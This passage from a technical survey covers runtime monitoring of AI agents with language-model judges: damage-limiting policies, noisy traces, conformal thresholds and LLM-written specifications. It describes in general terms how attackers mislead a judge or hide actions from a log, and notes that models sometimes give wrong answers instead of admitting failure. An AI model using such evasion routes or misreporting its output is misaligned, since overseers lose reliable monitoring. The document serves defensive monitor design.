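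*Sapien* (2026) describes a way to limit the harm when a judge wrongly approves something. Its policies are ordinary code that can ask a language model a narrow yes-or-no question, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. The model receives only the document and the email, which gives an attacker fewer places to plant instructions than a full trace would. A "yes" from the model can't permit anything the rest of the policy forbids. If the policy allows only a single email to Alice, a fooled judge may let a bad summary reach her, but the policy still blocks emails to anyone else.

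Policy B lacks this protection because the answer "not personal" permits a message to a stranger. A developer could add the protection by allowing only approved recipients and having the judge check messages to them too, but the assistant could then no longer send "Invoice 4471" to a new supplier.

### Monitors that allow for wrong labels

According to Ferrando, an exact monitor, one whose verdicts involve no guesswork, exists if and only if any two traces it cannot distinguish require the same verdict. If the monitor receives only the judge's labels, and the labels are sometimes wrong, two traces can have the same labels but require different verdicts, and no logic applied afterwards can recover the difference. The monitor could block every ambiguous action, but it would then block harmless ones as well.

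Dropping apparently irrelevant events can cause the same problem. Suppose a rule requires an approval within the last six events. If an engineer filters routine diagnostic events out of the log, an old approval will look recent.

Ferrando's software, AgenticRV, lets a temporal monitor and a separate content check examine the same action, each with its own input. In one example, an agent repairs a computer system after an incident. The temporal monitor requires an approval and a recent backup before the repair, and the content check inspects the report the agent sends out. Ferrando proves that no forbidden action takes effect if every action passes through the gate, the gate handles actions one at a time, it rejects every forbidden action, and blocking works. A judge that misses some violations fails the third condition, so the theorem doesn't cover policy B.

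Runtime verification researchers have also studied unreliable events directly. Messages from NASA's Mars Science Laboratory sometimes arrive out of order, and drones lose some of their telemetry. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, consider four kinds of noise, in which an event is lost, repeated, swapped with its neighbour or replaced by another. A verdict is trustworthy under some kind of noise if the monitor reaches it on the received trace only when the original trace would have led to the same verdict. Applying this definition to policy A, which forbids transfers after the user has revoked access, gives the following results:

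| Noise | Is "violated" trustworthy? | Is "inconclusive" trustworthy? |
|---|---|---|
| an event is lost | yes | no, the lost event may be the revocation |
| an event is repeated | yes | yes |
| neighbouring events swap places | no, the transfer may have come first | no |
| an event is replaced | no | no |

A judge's wrong label replaces one event with another. For example, a typed revocation may reach the monitor as an ordinary message. Neither of the monitor's verdicts is then trustworthy. Ferguson and colleagues also prove that an unlimited number of replacements can turn any trace into any other of the same length. The received trace then shows only how many events occurred.

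Their framework describes which changes are possible, but not how likely they are. A judge that errs once in a million messages therefore looks the same as one that errs half the time. Machine learning researchers routinely report measured error rates, which would distinguish the two.

A different approach builds the doubt into the logic. Herd, Kelly and Stolle, in *Temporal Monitoring of Agent Beliefs Under Uncertainty with Subjective LTL*, replace true and false with three numbers that add up to 1: belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. With r observations in favour of a predicate and s against it,

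b = r / (r + s + W), d = s / (r + s + W), u = W / (r + s + W)

where W is usually 2. Suppose the user types "let's hold off on payments for now", and a judge reads the conversation eight times. Seven readings conclude that the user has revoked access and one disagrees, so b is 0.7, d is 0.1 and u is 0.2. With ten times as many readings and the same split, b rises to 0.85 and u falls to 0.02. A monitor that blocks transfers when b is at least 0.8 and u is at most 0.1 would act in the second case but not in the first.

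But repeated readings by one model are hardly independent evidence, so the second set of numbers overstates how much is known. Herd and colleagues let the designer choose how to combine observations, and some of the available methods are meant for dependent observations.

The approach suits a question that stays open over many events, such as whether the user still consents to payments. It suits policy B less well, because every message raises a new question. If the monitor pools evidence from all messages, many harmless ones can dilute the evidence about a single leak. Herd and colleagues illustrate their logic on a simple example and leave designing thresholds for particular applications to later work, so nobody yet knows how well the approach performs with a real judge.

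### Language models as writers of monitors

Engineers usually write requirements in English, and turning them into temporal logic is slow and error-prone even for experts. In *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification*, Cohen and Peled (2024) have a language model translate the English into past-time temporal logic and then write a monitor for the formula. Some of the prompts have the model check its own output. They also warn that language models sometimes give a wrong answer instead of reporting that they can't produce the right one.

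Unlike a judge's mistake about a message, a mistake in a specification affects every run, but a person can catch it by checking the specification once, before the monitor goes into use. However, few users can read temporal logic well enough to notice the mistake.

*The Power of Reframing* (2026) presents LLMon, a tool that doesn't require users to read formulas. A language model rewords the user's description in several ways and writes a monitor for each version. LLMon then searches for traces on which the monitors disagree and describes the differences in words, so that the user can pick the intended meaning. For policy A, a useful trace would be "revoke, grant, transfer". A user who accepts this trace wants the later grant to override the revocation, while one who rejects it wants revocation to be permanent.

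Mendoza, at Stanford University, and co-authors at Stanford and NASA's Ames Research Center measured how well a similar idea works. The system in Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Requirements Formalization*, is called ARTEMIS. It works as follows:

1. A language model splits the requirement into parts and translates each into a restricted form of English in which every phrase has one exact meaning. "Upon limit", for example, refers to the first time that a reading exceeds its limit, and "whenever limit" to every time.
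2. The model produces several candidates for each part, and fixed rules translate them into temporal logic.
3. ARTEMIS shows the user a short trace that about half of the candidates allow, and asks whether the system should be able to behave that way.
4. It discards the candidates that conflict with the answer and repeats the question with a new trace until the remaining candidates agree.

Each answer removes about half of the candidates, so about ten questions are enough even for 700. In the tests, no requirement needed more than 11 traces, while an earlier tool needed up to 93.

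The researchers tested ARTEMIS on 218 real requirements from areas such as medical ventilators, autopilots and nuclear robots. Experts had listed the acceptable readings of each requirement, and one ventilator requirement had 64. With ten attempts per requirement, ARTEMIS found an acceptable formula 1.57 times as often as the best alternative when both used Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the more complex robot requirements, it succeeded 38% of the time with GPT-4.1, while the alternatives never did.

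For 31 of the 218 requirements (14.2%), the model produced no acceptable formula in up to 1,000 attempts. Answering questions about traces can't help in these cases, because the right formula isn't among the candidates. The figure of 11 traces doesn't account for this problem, because the researchers added the experts' formulas to the candidates before counting. They also simulated the user with a program that always answered according to an expert's formula, whereas real users would make mistakes. Both language models date from 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

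Related work on proof rather than monitoring has had similar results. The system in *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the properties and a conventional program to check them. It reached 46.5% accuracy on nine systems from the aerospace company Lockheed Martin, which was about as good as an existing NASA tool, and it raised fewer false alarms.

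A correct formula should go to a formal monitor rather than into a language model judge's instructions. Alamdari and colleagues gave language models the same rules about order in loose English, in precise English, and in precise English with the formula attached. None of the three versions reliably improved the models' accuracy. Ferrando similarly argues that language models can propose specifications and predict events, but that building monitors and enforcing rules "must remain formal".

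### Systems that behave randomly

A monitor can often reach a verdict sooner if it has information about the system. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) describe a system in which either an error or a harmless event r will happen exactly once. For the rule "no error ever occurs", an ordinary three-valued monitor can never reach the verdict true, because it cannot rule out a later error. A monitor that takes the system's behaviour into account can reach that verdict as soon as r happens.

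For a system that includes a language model, such information is usually statistical. A three-valued monitor can never reach a verdict on "Every payment is eventually confirmed". Esparza and Fischer (2025), in *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems*, replace the verdict with a prediction and a confidence score. The prediction is guaranteed to become correct eventually, and the confidence score then grows without limit. But the guarantee includes no deadline, so a user can't be sure at any given time that the prediction has settled.

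*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, van der Maas and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that estimate risk when they can't observe the system's state directly. Their learned model gives each probability as a range, such as 8% to 12%, where ProbGuard would give a single number. The ranges make it harder to mistake a guess from a few runs for a firm estimate. In the paper's experiments, these monitors compared favourably with monitors trained on data alone.

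Runtime verification researchers have also begun to measure language models themselves. Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, estimate how likely a model's classification is to survive small changes in the wording. Their conference version has "statistical runtime verification" in its title. For each sentence, the method does the following:

1. It replaces randomly chosen words with words of similar meaning, producing up to 1,000 variants.
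2. It runs the model on each variant and records the model's confidence in the second most likely answer. A high value means that the model nearly changed its mind.
3. It checks whether these values follow a bell curve, and rescales them if they don't.
4. It uses the curve to estimate the share of variants for which the answer would change.

The estimates were within 1 percentage point of the true share on networks small enough for an exact count. For some aircraft collision avoidance networks, the exact count had not finished after 24 hours, while the estimate took less than 16 minutes. Nobody can run the exact count on a language model, so the evidence for accuracy comes from much smaller networks.

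A developer could use this method to check whether the judge for policy B still recognises "now that she's on dialysis" as personal after a slight rewording. But a thousand runs per message would be too slow for checking live traffic, and testing random rewordings gives little evidence of how the judge would handle an attacker, who needs only one that works. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, a machine learning paper by Rauba, Wei and Van Der Schaar, offers a related test of whether a change to the input alters a model's responses by more than chance. The test also controls the error rate when an auditor tries many changes.

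### Setting a threshold from past cases

Conformal prediction is a statistical technique, popular in machine learning, that uses past cases to set a threshold with a known limit on errors. Suppose a developer has collected n messages that violated policy B, and the judge has given each a score. To miss at most a share α of future violations, the developer can take these steps:

1. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest.
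2. Compute k = α(n + 1), rounded down.
3. Flag every message that scores at least as high as the kth lowest.

With 99 past violations and α at 5%, k is 5. If the next violation comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the chance that it scores below the fifth-lowest past violation is at most 5%.

This reasoning holds even if the judge is bad, but the threshold is then so low that the monitor flags nearly everything. With fewer than 19 past violations, k is zero and the monitor has to flag every message. Ray's judges probably blocked everything at the 5% limit for much the same reason.

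The technique can also limit the false alarms that add up over a task. The developer takes 99 harmless past tasks, records the highest message score in each, and flags only messages that score above the fifth-highest of these 99 scores. At most 5% of similar harmless tasks will then contain a false alarm, compared with 39.5% in the earlier example. The limit holds even if the errors within a task are closely related, because the calculation treats each task as a single case. But the higher threshold makes the monitor miss more violations.

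Runtime verification researchers have already taken up conformal prediction. Three papers in dblp's list for their 2025 conference have the word "conformal" in their titles. They are about shields for agents with imperfect perception, predicting violations, and detecting anomalies.

### Is a fallible guarantee worth having?

A formal methods researcher could object that a guarantee that depends on a fallible judge is not a guarantee. Könighofer and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the learning-based safety methods they reviewed could not offer strict guarantees "or even soft probabilistic guarantees". They added that such methods, like testing, can often show that failures exist but not that they are absent.

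Conformal prediction partly answers this objection because it gives a probabilistic guarantee under a stated condition, that new cases resemble the old ones. A shield's guarantee is also conditional, since it holds only while the surroundings behave as the designer described. If a bank knows that its monitor misses at most 5% of leaks like past ones, it can decide whether to have staff check some messages as well. If the bank insisted on exact predicates, it would have no monitor for policy B.

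The bound is also only an average, so a monitor that misses 5% of leaks overall might miss almost no passport numbers but 40% of medical details. The developer can set a separate threshold for each type of data, but then needs at least 19 past violations of each type for a 5% limit.

The objection is strongest when someone is attacking the system, because an attacker can send messages unlike the old cases. A stated error bound is well worth having for honest mistakes, but a developer who expects attacks needs other evidence.

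### Measuring monitors by their mistakes

Runtime verification researchers have usually judged their monitors by speed and by how much the specification language can express. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019), for example, reports that its prototype could handle hundreds of events per second in a rich language and several thousand in a simpler one. These figures show whether a monitor can keep up with the system. A proof can establish that the verdicts are right if the predicates are exact, but if a judge supplies the predicates, researchers have to measure how often the judge is wrong.

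A shared benchmark for this purpose would need labelled traces of both violations and ordinary work, because false alarms can only be measured on ordinary work. Most traces should be of ordinary work, since harm is rare in real use. The traces would also need to record approvals and revocations, which existing agent benchmarks often omit.

Researchers could then compare monitors by their error-rate curves. Each setting of a judge's threshold gives one miss rate and one false-alarm rate. Suppose one monitor misses 5% of violations with 4% false alarms, and another misses 10% with 0.5% false alarms. These two points don't show which monitor is better, but the full curves would show how many violations the first misses when it is also limited to 0.5% false alarms. For long tasks, researchers should also report errors per task, because small error rates per message can still disrupt a large share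 of the work.

Adversarial testing would supply the evidence about attacks that conformal prediction can't. Testers try to get a forbidden action past the monitor, and researchers report how often the testers succeed and how much effort it takes. This is useful even for a monitor with a soundness proof, because the proof covers every trace only as the monitor receives it. Testers can look for actions that never reach the log or for wording that misleads the judge.

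Runtime verification tools could in turn help keep learned judges within their measured error rates after release. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking facts, notes that ordinary past-time temporal logic can't directly express a limit on the false-alarm rate over a moving window, because it has no arithmetic. Other runtime verification languages have arithmetic, so an engineer could write a rule such as "at most 1% of the last 1,000 harmless messages set off an alarm". Someone would still have to review the alarms and record which were false.
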